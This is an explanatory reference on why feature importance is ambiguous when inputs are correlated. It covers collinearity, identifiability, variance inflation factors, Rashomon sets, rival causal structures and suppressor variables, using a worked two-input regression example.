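# Feature importance with correlated inputs: why it cannot be pinned down, and how credit is divided

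## What are feature importance and correlated inputs?

Feature importance is a score of how much an input of a predictive model matters. A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity from measured ones. A lender's model, for instance, uses an applicant's income, existing debts and requested loan to estimate the probability of default. The measured quantities are called features, inputs or predictors, and the quantity the model predicts is called the target. Analysts use importance scores to decide which measurements to collect, look for faults in a model, explain a decision to the person it affects, or learn about the process that produced the data.

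The scores become hard to interpret when inputs carry overlapping information. For example, the records of Lending Club, an online lending platform, include both the amount of each loan and the monthly instalment. Bigger loans usually have bigger instalments, so you can estimate either figure fairly well from the other. The estimate is imperfect because the instalment also depends on the term and the interest rate. Without interest, a $12,000 loan costs $333 a month over 36 months and $200 a month over 60. If a model uses both columns and predicts default well, the share of that success due to each column depends on how "importance" is defined, and under some definitions the data cannot determine it.

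### Correlation and linear regression

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two variables follow a straight line:

Corr(U, V) = cov(U, V) / (σ_U σ_V)

Here cov(U, V), the covariance, is the average product of the two variables' departures from their means, and σ_U and σ_V are their standard deviations. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between loan amount and instalment in Lending Club loans issued from 2007 to 2016. *Determining Secondary Attributes for Credit Evaluation in P2P Lending* (2020), which starts from a wider extract with 151 columns, reports a correlation of 0.9 or above for the same pair and drops the instalment for that reason. Dropping it may reduce accuracy only slightly, but this does not make the instalment unimportant, because the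 same correlation would have justified dropping the loan amount instead.

Collinearity is the broader term for any case in which the other inputs together predict one input exactly or nearly, even if no two inputs are near-duplicates. For example, income equals spending plus savings, so any two of those columns determine the third.

Linear regression is the simplest model in which to see the consequences. It predicts the target with a weighted sum,

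prediction = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

and the usual fitting method, least squares, picks the coefficients b that make the average squared error smallest. As Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, explains, a coefficient reflects the influence of a one-unit change in its input while the other inputs stay fixed. With correlated inputs that condition matters a great deal. Two borrowers with the same instalment and different loan amounts must differ in term or interest rate, so the coefficient on loan amount partly reflects those differences. A plot of default against loan amount alone shows something else, because the instalment and everything else vary along with the amount. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* draws the same contrast.

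Coefficients also depend on units. The coefficient on height is a hundred times larger in metres than in centimetres, so analysts often standardise inputs first by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

Explained variance measures how well the whole model predicts the target. It is the variance of the target minus the variance of the model's errors, and R² is explained variance divided by the target's variance. Many importance scores are attempts to assign parts of the explained variance to individual inputs.

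### The running example

A small artificial case makes the difficulty exact. Two inputs, X1 and X2, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is

Y = X1 + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both inputs. All these quantities follow a joint normal distribution, so no elaborate model can beat a linear one. X2 is idle, in the sense that it does not appear in the equation. The variance of Y is 2, half from X1 and half from noise. The best model therefore has an explained variance of 1 and an R² of 0.5.

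The table applies three common measures to this case, and to a variant in which the correlation is 0.

| Measure | X1, correlation 0 | X2, correlation 0 | X1, correlation 0.9 | X2, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient in the two-input model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance that the input explains alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Explained variance lost on removing the input and refitting | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

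With uncorrelated inputs the three measures give identical answers, and this does not depend on X2 being idle. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, starts from the variance of the target in a linear model. For two inputs with coefficients β1 and β2, variances v1 and v2, correlation ρ and noise variance σ², it is

Var(Y) = β1²v1 + β2²v2 + 2β1β2√(v1v2)·ρ + σ²

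When ρ is 0, the joint term vanishes and each input contributes β²v. An input explains this same amount of variance when used alone, and the model's explained variance falls by this amount when the input is removed. For standardised inputs, the amount also equals the squared coefficient, so every measure gives the same ranking. Grömping writes that uncorrelated inputs allow a "simple and unique answer".

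At a correlation of 0.9, the measures no longer agree. X2 alone explains 0.81 of a possible 1 because it is a good stand-in for X1. Removing X1 loses only 0.19, because X2 carries most of the same information. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the removal loss in a linear model as the squared coefficient times the part of the input's variance that cannot be predicted from the other inputs. Here that is 1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.19. If the data include an exact copy of the input, the second factor is 0, so the removal loss is 0 however large the coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that figure as technically correct, since the copy makes the input dispensable, but worry that users will read it as proof that the target does not depend on the input.

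All three measures still place X1 first in the running example, but X2's importance is either 81 per cent of X1's or zero, depending on the measure. In other data, the order can change too. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) gives an example using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Each input's score is based on how much the splits on it improve the fit. The inputs that drive the target score highest when all inputs are independent or when the correlation between them is uniform. When the correlation is uneven, inputs that are pure noise score highest.

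Outside linear models, importance measures can disagree even when the inputs are independent. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a target that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses comes up heads. Either toss alone carries no information about the target, but both together determine it. Measures that assess one input at a time therefore disagree with measures that remove inputs from the full set.

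### Three meanings of importance

The numbers in the table differ because they answer different questions. Three broad questions share the word "importance", and they have separate names here.

Model reliance is how much one fitted model's predictions or accuracy depend on an input. To measure it, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) takes a model fixed in advance, switches the input's values between cases, and divides the resulting error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance.

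An input's predictive information is the improvement in prediction that the input makes possible. It depends on the data rather than on the fitted model. An analyst must also specify which other inputs are already available, because an input may be informative alone but add nothing to the others. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, whether one of them is strictly necessary for the best prediction, or whether some chosen set of others could replace it. They point out that no single score can answer more than one of these questions.

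Causal effect is how the target would change if somebody changed the input. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who make the same three-way distinction, illustrate causal effect by asking how an outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger.

An analyst could truthfully call X2 in the running example essential, informative, redundant or inert, depending on the question. If X1 was never recorded, the best available model predicts 0.9·X2 and so relies on X2 entirely. X2 carries substantial predictive information alone (0.81), but none beyond X1. If the equation for Y describes a real mechanism, which correlations alone cannot establish, changing X2 would not change Y.

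In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make such distinctions precise by defining what it means for an input to have no importance. An input has no importance to a prediction function if changing it alone never changes the output. It adds no information beyond the other inputs if the target is independent of it once the others are known. It has no causal effect if setting it to a new value does not change the target's distribution. In one of their examples, two inputs are identical and the prediction function is ½·x1 + ½·x2. The function depends on both inputs, but neither adds information beyond the other. They also prove conditions under which the definitions coincide. For instance, if an experimenter assigns an input at random, having no association with the target and having no effect on it are equivalent.

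The ambiguity is older than machine learning. Grömping describes three types of importance that Achen set out in a 1982 book on regression. Theoretical importance, which other authors call causal importance, is the raw coefficient. Dispersion importance is the standardised coefficient. Level importance is the coefficient times the input's mean, which measures the input's contribution to the average level of the target. Both inputs in the running example have a level importance of 0 because their means are 0.

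Much of the disagreement between methods comes from mixing up these questions. Ewald and colleagues fit a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals, with 12 inputs such as temperature, season and humidity, and score the inputs in two ways. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the existing model's predictions become. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out importance) refits the model without the input, as in the last row of the table above. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six inputs, but in different orders. The orders can differ because permutation importance measures how much one model relies on an input, while LOCO measures how much information the input adds to the others.

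Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and others in which people from industry and science mostly picked a feature importance method for superficial reasons, such as its year of publication or whether its output matched their intuition. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) applies one scoring method to four models of the same Boston data set and gets meaningfully different importances. It argues that practitioners "routinely conflate" such model-based scores with the real relationship between input and target, and have probably made business and medical decisions on that basis. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing these scores, warns that predictive importance does not imply a causal effect and that estimates can depend on correlated or redundant inputs.

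### Global and local scores

A global score describes an input's importance over a whole dataset or population, and a local score describes its part in a single case. In the running example, local importance can be measured by how far an input moves a prediction from the average prediction, which is 0 for the model that predicts X1. The local score of X1 is then 2 in a case where X1 is 2, but 0 in a case where X1 is 0, even though X1 is the only input the model uses. Some global scores summarize local ones. The signed local scores here average to 0, so a useful summary must first drop the signs. The average of their squares is 1, the same as the explained variance.

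*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) combines the distinction between local and global explanations with one between explaining a model and explaining a natural phenomenon, and describes a typical user for each combination. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused credit needs a local explanation of the model. An engineer checking how sensitive a model is to each input needs a global explanation of the model. Someone looking for a tumour in a patient's scan needs a local explanation of nature, because the model is only a tool for finding the tumour. A scientist ranking genes by their relation to a disease needs a global explanation of nature.

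When inputs are correlated, the engineer and the scientist want different things from an importance score. If several genes rise and fall together, a model may predict accurately from a few of them, and the engineer wants to see those few. Catav and colleagues argue that, for the scientist, genes with the same information about the disease are equally important, so a score that favours the ones the model happened to use is misleading. Their argument is persuasive for a scientist listing candidates to study in the laboratory, but weaker for one who wants to know which gene acts on the disease, because genes with the same information about a disease can differ in their effect on it.

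### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data fixes it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Suppose that two numbers, a and b, are unknown and that an observer only ever sees their sum:

a = 3, b = 7: the observer sees 10
a = 8, b = 2: the observer sees 10

If we observe only the sum of two numbers, we can identify the sum but not the separate numbers, even with a million more observations. *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, part of the documentation for the statistical modelling language Stan, gives a version with noise, in which the data scatter around the sum of two parameters. Adding any constant to one parameter and subtracting it from the other leaves the probability of every possible dataset unchanged.

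Lack of identifiability, too little data and an unclear question are three different problems. Every entry in the table above is identifiable, including the 0.81 and the 0.19, but more data will not reconcile those two figures because they measure different things. The coefficients of the running example are also identifiable, because unlimited data would settle them at 1 and 0 at a correlation of 0.9. If X2 were an exact copy of X1, even unlimited data would determine only the sum of the two coefficients, and any split of that sum would predict equally well.

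## Why do many different models fit correlated inputs equally well?

When two inputs take nearly the same values, a model can replace one with the other and predict almost as well as before. The loss in accuracy depends on the correlation between them, and it is zero when they are exact copies.

### Exact copies

If X2 always equals X1, then

b1·X1 + b2·X2 = (b1 + b2)·X1

The coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) therefore give the same prediction in every case. *Modelos Empiricos de Pos-Dupla Selecao por LASSO* (2025), a paper on statistical models of air transport, writes one regression equation in several such forms, including one that puts all of b1 + b2 on the first input and one that puts it all on the second. These forms make identical errors, so even unlimited data can determine only the sum.

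Exact dependence among three or more columns has the same effect. If income always equals spending plus savings, an analyst can add 5 to the coefficient on income and subtract 5 from each of the other two without changing any prediction. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) handles a similar problem with its columns for year and business sector by requiring coefficients to sum to zero. This rule is a convention for picking one of many equivalent sets of coefficients. Training methods that penalise large coefficients can also return a single set, but the penalty rather than the data determines which one.

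### Near-copies

Suppose that the correlation ρ is below 1, and start from the best model. Moving an amount d of weight from X1 to X2 changes the prediction by d·(X2 − X1). In the running example the best model's errors are pure noise, independent of both inputs, so the change simply adds its own mean square to the squared error:

added error = d²·Var(X2 − X1) = d²·(1 + 1 − 2ρ) = 2d²(1 − ρ)

Replacing the coefficients (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5) moves a weight of d = 0.5 from X1 to X2. This adds 0.05 to an unavoidable error of 1 when the correlation is 0.9, and 0.005 when it is 0.99. Moving the same weight in the other direction, to (1.5, −0.5), adds the same error but gives X2 a negative coefficient, even though X2 and the target rise and fall together.

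Other changes to the coefficients are expensive. If the two coefficients differ from the best ones by u and v, then

added error = ½(1 + ρ)(u + v)² + ½(1 − ρ)(u − v)²

The first term is the loss from getting the sum of the coefficients wrong, and the second is the loss from getting their difference wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, a mistake in the sum adds 19 times as much loss as a mistake of the same size in the difference. At 0.99, it adds 199 times as much.

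In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for any number of inputs. Changing the coefficients in a given direction worsens the fit more when the matching combination of inputs varies more in the data. Physicists call large movements that take little energy "soft modes", and Sharma and colleagues use the term for directions in which the coefficients can change a lot with little effect on the fit. With two correlated inputs, the soft mode is the difference X1 − X2, which hardly varies, so its coefficient hardly affects the predictions.

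### How precisely a sample determines a coefficient

If very different coefficients predict almost equally well, a small sample cannot reliably distinguish between them. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows which part of the data a coefficient comes from. Regressing X1 on the other inputs leaves a residual, the part of X1 that they do not predict. The slope of the target on this residual equals the coefficient of X1 in the full regression. Udny Yule published an early version of the theorem in 1907, Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved a special case in 1933, and Michael Lovell generalised it in 1963.

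In the running example the residual is X1 − ρX2, which has variance 1 − ρ². The theorem then gives

b1 = cov(X1 − ρX2, Y) / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the regression estimates b1 from the 19 per cent of X1's variance that the other input does not explain. At 0.99, only 2 per cent is left. The loss from removing X1 and refitting was the same 0.19, so an input's coefficient is hard to estimate when the other inputs can easily replace it.

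The variance of the estimate follows. In a regression with one input, the slope has a variance equal to the noise variance σ² divided by the sum of the input's squared departures from its mean. Here the residual plays the part of the input, and over n cases its squares sum to about n(1 − ρ²). Hence

Var(b1) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives the formula for many inputs, which replaces ρ² with R_j², the share of input j's variance that all the other inputs explain together. The variance inflation factor (VIF), 1/(1 − R_j²), is the factor by which collinearity multiplies the variance of input j's coefficient. In the running example, the VIF is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At 0.99, 100 cases provide about as much information on b1 as two cases with uncorrelated inputs.

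The estimates of b1 and b2 also err in opposite directions: when one is too high, the other tends to be too low. Most of the error therefore cancels in their sum and builds up in their difference:

Var(b1 + b2) = 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ))
Var(b1 − b2) = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

The table gives the results for the running example with 100 cases. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples.

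| Quantity | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error of (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Variance inflation factor | 1 | 5.3 | 50 | infinite |
| Standard error of each coefficient | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.71 | undefined |
| Standard error of their sum | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of their difference | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.41 | undefined |

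The true coefficients have a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the sample gives a good estimate of the sum, slightly better than with uncorrelated inputs, because X1 + X2 varies more. But the estimated difference has a standard error of 1.41, so it is negative in about 24 per cent of samples, and the idle input then has the larger coefficient.

A small accident of sampling is enough to cause such a reversal. At 0.99, the covariances of X1 and X2 with the target are 1 and 0.99, which give the correct coefficients, 1 and 0. Suppose that in one sample the second covariance comes out as 1.01. The formula then gives

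b1 = (1 − 0.99 × 1.01) / 0.0199 ≈ 0.005
b2 = (1.01 − 0.99 × 1) / 0.0199 ≈ 1.005

A change of 0.02 in one covariance moved almost all the weight to the idle input. Sharma and colleagues show that least squares divides the difference between the two inputs' correlations with the target by 1 − ρ, so the effect of any chance variation in that difference grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

### When more data help

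If inputs are exactly dependent, their coefficients are strictly non-identified, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. More data does help if the dependence is only approximate. The coefficients are then weakly identified, so a unique answer exists, and the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n. At a correlation of 0.99, each coefficient needs about 5,000 cases to reach the standard error of 0.10 that 100 cases give with uncorrelated inputs.

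Writers on collinearity often make claims that hold for only exact or only near dependence. O'Brien quotes a 1984 econometrics textbook by Johnston, which says that more data are no help if they are "more of the same". O'Brien accepts that such data leave the collinearity unchanged, but says they make the coefficients more precise unless the collinearity is perfect. He also cites the econometrician Arthur Goldberger, who noted that textbooks devote many pages to multicollinearity and few to small samples, a problem he proposed calling "micronumerosity". *A Perspective on Multicollinearity* states that larger samples or a better-fitting model can compensate for any degree of multicollinearity, which is true of near dependence, however severe, but not of exact dependence.

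Some papers call coefficients "unidentifiable" when they are only weakly identified. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) applies the word to pairs of regression inputs with an absolute cosine above 0.95, and excludes them. Cosine is a measure of similarity that works like a correlation, and if it is read as one, the cut-off corresponds to a VIF of about 10. *Minimax Synthesis of Network Mechanisms* (2026) finds that the total for a group of nearly collinear candidates is identifiable, but calls the split among them unidentifiable. Strictly speaking, the split is identifiable too, since the paper describes its variance as inflated but not infinite. The advice to report the total is sound either way.

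The distinction between weakly identified and unidentified coefficients can also stop mattering in practice. Sharma and colleagues analyse simulated data on 40,000 particles in a glass-forming liquid, with 60 inputs that include the same physical quantities averaged over ten different distances. One combination of these inputs has a variance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is not exactly zero, so the coefficients count as weakly identified, but by the variance formula, estimating the coefficient on that combination to within 0.1 would take more than 10¹⁵ particles.

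Their other main dataset describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 inputs, and the target is the temperature below which a material superconducts. One input, an average of atomic radius, has a VIF of around 10,000 and one of the largest coefficients. In samples of 810 materials, the spread of many coefficients from sample to sample was as large as the coefficients themselves. In samples twenty times larger, the spread shrank substantially, as the theory predicts, but the average coefficients stayed almost the same. Two measures of average atomic mass still had coefficients with opposite signs, even though they correlate strongly with each other and in the same direction with the target.

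Two similar inputs can have opposite coefficients, because each coefficient describes an input's effect with the other inputs fixed. If the true equation were Y = 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 + noise, for example, both inputs would still correlate positively with the target. Sharma and colleagues treat the opposite signs as physically inconsistent, which goes too far as a general rule, but their warning is right for anyone who reads each coefficient as the overall importance of a physical quantity.

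*Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (Frisch, 1934) describes a case in which more data give precise but meaningless coefficients. Three variables obey two exact linear equations, so all the observations lie on a line, which "does not contain enough information to determine a plane", and the formula for each regression coefficient becomes 0/0. If the measurements contain errors, the formula returns a definite number, but this number is one measurement error divided by another. Frisch calls the result "fictitious determinateness".

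For example, let X1, X2 and Y be three measurements of the same quantity, each with its own independent error. Least squares gives X1 and X2 weights in inverse proportion to their error variances. With enough data the analyst would know these weights precisely, but they would describe the quality of the measuring instruments, not the relation between the variables. Frisch believed that a substantial part of the then-recent regression work on economic data was nonsense for this reason.

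### Why fixed cut-offs for variance inflation mislead

Later economists tried to develop a test for collinearity. Farrar and Glauber (1964), in *Multicollinearity in regression analysis; the problem revisited*, used truly independent inputs as the standard, but a critic replied that least squares doesn't require inputs to be independent. Many analysts instead use a rule of thumb, treating a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 10, or even above 4, as a serious problem.

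O'Brien objects that the VIF is only one of several factors in the variance of a coefficient. One of his hypothetical regressions has a VIF of 1.25, 100 cases and an R² of 0.40. Another has a VIF of 40, 1,585 cases and an R² of 0.95. By the cut-offs, the first would be acceptable and the second would not. Yet the variance of the coefficient is only a sixth as large in the second, because the bigger sample and smaller noise more than offset the collinearity.

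He adds that the usual remedies can do more harm than the collinearity. In the running example, an analyst who drops X1 because of the correlation gets a coefficient of about 0.9 on X2, with a standard error of 0.11 for 100 cases. The estimate looks precise, but X2 now stands in for the missing X1, so its coefficient no longer measures the effect of X2 with X1 held fixed.

A low VIF does not guarantee a precise coefficient. The same model can be written with the sum X1 + X2 and the difference X1 − X2 as inputs instead of X1 and X2. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, so both have a VIF of 1, and the predictions don't change. But if X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, their difference barely varies, so its coefficient still has a standard error of 0.71 with 100 cases.

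*Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2024) confirms that a VIF far above the cut-offs may be harmless, but only if the regression is perfectly specified, meaning that it has the right inputs in the right form. Otherwise, collinearity can lead analysts to report effects that do not exist, whether the VIF is high or low. So O'Brien's argument shows only that a high VIF is not in itself a reason to distrust a regression.

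The VIF also does not show which inputs depend on one another. *Multicollinearity*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, proposes a more informative diagnosis that looks for each near dependency separately and estimates how much it degrades each coefficient. This usually shows which columns are involved, and an analyst needs to know that before deciding what other data to collect.

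### Models that are not linear

In a linear model, the coefficients determine the prediction for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. Flexible models such as random forests and neural networks have more freedom. Take two yes/no inputs that agree in 99 of every 100 cases, and four rules for predicting a yes:

- the first input is yes
- the second input is yes
- both inputs are yes
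- at least one input is yes

All four rules make the same prediction whenever the inputs agree, so their error rates differ by at most one percentage point. But one rule uses only the first input, another uses only the second, and the other two use both.

The same holds for numerical inputs. If two functions agree on every combination of inputs that occurs, they have the same error even if they differ elsewhere. When x2 is an exact copy of x1, only combinations with x1 = x2 occur. The functions x1, x2 and x1 + 100(x1 − x2)² are then equally accurate, although their outputs change very differently when only one input changes.

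In the running example, every combination of X1 and X2 is possible, but some are extremely rare. At a correlation of 0.9, the two inputs differ by more than 2 in about 8 cases per million. A model that is wrong by 3 units in those cases, but predicts X1 in all others, adds only about 0.00007 to the mean squared error. A sample of 10,000 cases would probably contain no evidence against it. But if an analyst pairs each value of X1 with the X2 of a randomly chosen other case, the two values differ by more than 2 in about 16 per cent of the pairs. A measure of reliance based on such pairs can therefore vary greatly between models that are almost equally accurate on real cases.

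A trained model's predictions in these regions depend on the learning method. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained random forests on 200 points from a case much like the running example, with the target equal to x1 plus a little noise and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended mainly on x1, as they should. In the empty regions, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. A tree has no training cases there, so it uses an average from a neighbouring region that has data. For some trees that region has similar values of x1, and for others it has similar values of x2.

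In another simulation, with ten inputs, Hooker and Mentch found that the response curves of neural networks varied more between training runs when two inputs were correlated. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly with and without the correlation, but the test favoured them because the true relation was linear, so they happened to extrapolate correctly. No method can learn from data what happens at combinations of inputs that do not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy, where computing an importance score may involve evaluating the model on pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also attributes unreliable explanations to this kind of extrapolation.

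### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when many different models fit about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. *VAR* (2025) presents a tool for exploring a collection of such models, called a Rashomon set, and credits Breiman with the underlying idea.

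Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define the set formally. Let F be a class of models, such as all linear models with two inputs, let L(f) be the error of model f, and let f* be the best model in the class. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)·L(f*) }

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* uses a slightly different definition, which allows a model's error to exceed that of a chosen reference model by up to a fixed amount ε. In the running example the best error is 1, so both definitions give the same set if the best model is the reference.

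With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the set contains every pair of coefficients with an added error of at most 0.01. To find the range for b1, suppose that it differs from its best value by u. The other coefficient can compensate best by shifting −ρu, which leaves an added error of u²(1 − ρ²). Therefore

largest possible u = √(0.01 / (1 − ρ²))

At a correlation of 0.9, b1 can lie anywhere from 0.77 to 1.23 and b2 from −0.23 to 0.23. At 0.99, the ranges widen to 0.29 to 1.71 for b1 and −0.71 to 0.71 for b2, but their sum stays between 0.90 and 1.10. The set at 0.99 includes the model with b1 = 0.3 and b2 = 0.7, which puts most of its weight on the idle input. An input's importance score can therefore differ widely between models in the set.

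Dong and Rudin show that for linear models, the set of models that fit about equally well depends only on the covariances among the inputs and the target. With two inputs, the set is an ellipse that gets longer and thinner as the correlation rises. If the inputs are exact copies, it becomes an infinite strip.

For decision trees with yes/no inputs, a search can find the Rashomon set, which contains the trees whose error is within a chosen tolerance. The best tree predicts the more common outcome for each combination of inputs. Reversing one of these predictions adds as many errors as the difference between the numbers of cases with each outcome for that combination. The search starts with the reversals that add the fewest errors and stops when the error exceeds the tolerance. Strong correlation leaves some combinations with very few cases, so reversing their predictions adds few errors, and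 the Rashomon set contains trees that disagree about those combinations.

The half-widths of the ranges, 0.23 and 0.71, equal the standard errors in the table because the tolerance of 0.01 happens to equal σ²/n for 100 cases, and both calculations measure how flat the error is around the best model. More data shrinks the standard errors but not the ranges. With 10,000 cases at a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient falls to 0.07, and the data clearly support (1, 0) over (0.3, 0.7). But (0.3, 0.7) stays in the Rashomon set because its predictions are still less than 1 per cent worse.

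## Why can observation alone not show which input drives the target?

In the running example, unlimited data would settle the coefficients at 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. These coefficients only describe how the target varies with the inputs in the recorded cases. Several mechanisms could have produced the same records, so we cannot conclude from the coefficients that X1 drives the target and X2 does not.

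### Rival causal stories

Each mechanism in the table can generate exactly the joint distribution of the running example, so a regression returns coefficients of 1 and 0 under all of them. The mechanisms differ in what would happen if somebody changed an input.

| Mechanism | Change in Y if somebody raises X1 by 1 | Change in Y if somebody raises X2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 acts on Y and on X2 | 1 | 0 |
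| X2 acts on X1, which acts on Y | 1 | 0.9 |
| Y acts on X1, which acts on X2 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable acts on X1 and Y, and X1 acts on X2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, X1 equals 0.9·X2 plus noise of variance 0.19, so raising X2 by 1 raises X1 by 0.9, which in turn raises Y. X2 still has a coefficient of 0 because it affects Y only through X1, which the regression holds fixed.

In the third row, X1 equals 0.5·Y plus noise of variance 0.5, so X1 is an effect of the target. Similarly, body temperature may predict an infection well, but cooling the patient does not cure the infection. In the fourth row, a hidden variable H of variance 1 could affect both X1 and Y, with X1 = 0.8·H + noise and Y = 1.25·H + noise. With noise variances of 0.36 and 0.44, these equations reproduce the variances of X1 and Y and their covariance of 1.

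Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, draw on an argument by Grömping about such cases. The causal structures X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y imply the same pattern of dependence, in which X and Y are associated but become independent once Z is known, so no importance score computed from observations can credit X in one case and not in the other. Janssen and colleagues therefore require a score to credit every input that has a causal path to or from the target, or shares a common cause with it. Under this rule, X2 gets credit in all four rows. The rule suits a scientist listing candidates for further study, but it does not show which input to change.

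An unrecorded variable can also mislead when the input lies on the causal path. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the historical example of scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption might suggest that citrus prevents the disease, yet boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because vitamin C is what prevents scurvy and boiling degrades it. The regression would have been accurate for fresh fruit but wrong in a new situation where consuming citrus no longer meant getting vitamin C.

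The table leaves out the reverse of the first row, in which X2 acts on Y and X1 only tracks X2. That mechanism could be detected because the regression would put all its weight on X2, but only if the data record X2 without error.

### A good proxy can beat a poor measurement of the cause

Suppose that the true driver of the target is a quantity T with variance 1, and that Y equals T plus independent noise. X2 is a direct but poor measurement of T. X1 merely tracks T, but does so closely:

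X1 = T + noise of variance 0.1
X2 = T + noise of variance 0.4

For instance, T could be a person's real exposure to tobacco smoke, X2 the number of cigarettes the person reports, and X1 the blood level of a substance the body makes from nicotine. Lowering that level with a drug would not undo the harm from smoking.

The variances of X1 and X2 are 1.1 and 1.4, and each has a covariance of 1 with the other and with T. Least squares therefore requires

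1.1·b1 + b2 = 1
b1 + 1.4·b2 = 1

The solution is b1 = 0.4/0.54 = 0.74 and b2 = 0.1/0.54 = 0.19. The proxy gets four times the weight of the direct measurement because its noise variance is a quarter as large.

The other measures from the first table of this reference agree with the coefficients. X1 alone explains 0.91 of T's variance, against 0.71 for X2. Removing X1 and refitting loses 0.21, while removing X2 loses only 0.02. All these figures are correct about prediction. But if a better instrument cut the noise in X2 to 0.05, X2 would become the more important input, even though the cause of Y had not changed. Frisch described this difficulty.

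### Inputs that earn weight by cancelling noise

An input can even get a large coefficient when it has no association with the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal s plus a disturbance d from the heartbeat. Another picks up only the heartbeat:

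x1 = s + d
x2 = d

Subtracting the second channel, x2, from the first recovers s exactly, so the best model has weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input.

If s and d are independent and each have variance 1, x2 alone explains nothing, but removing it loses half of the explained variance. In the running example, X2 alone explained 0.81 of the variance, but removing it lost nothing. Neither a high score for an input used by itself nor a large loss from removing it is evidence that the input is a cause.

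The suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and Meinecke's group, the average of the first channel differs between two experimental conditions and the average of the second does not, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has almost none. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The group warns that a surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

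Methods designed to explain machine-learning models have the same property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested these methods on artificial data where the important inputs were known, and most of them credited suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived formulas for the scores in a case with one informative input and one suppressor. Permutation importance credits the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give the informative input a score of 1.91 and the suppressor 0.51.

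*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven methods with this behaviour, including common versions of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and age then scores as important. The paper argues that such scores are not reliable for checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change.

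That argument is sound for discovery and intervention, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants to know which inputs a model needs to predict well. The model would do worse without the age column, so a score of zero for age would mislead an engineer deciding which columns to keep.

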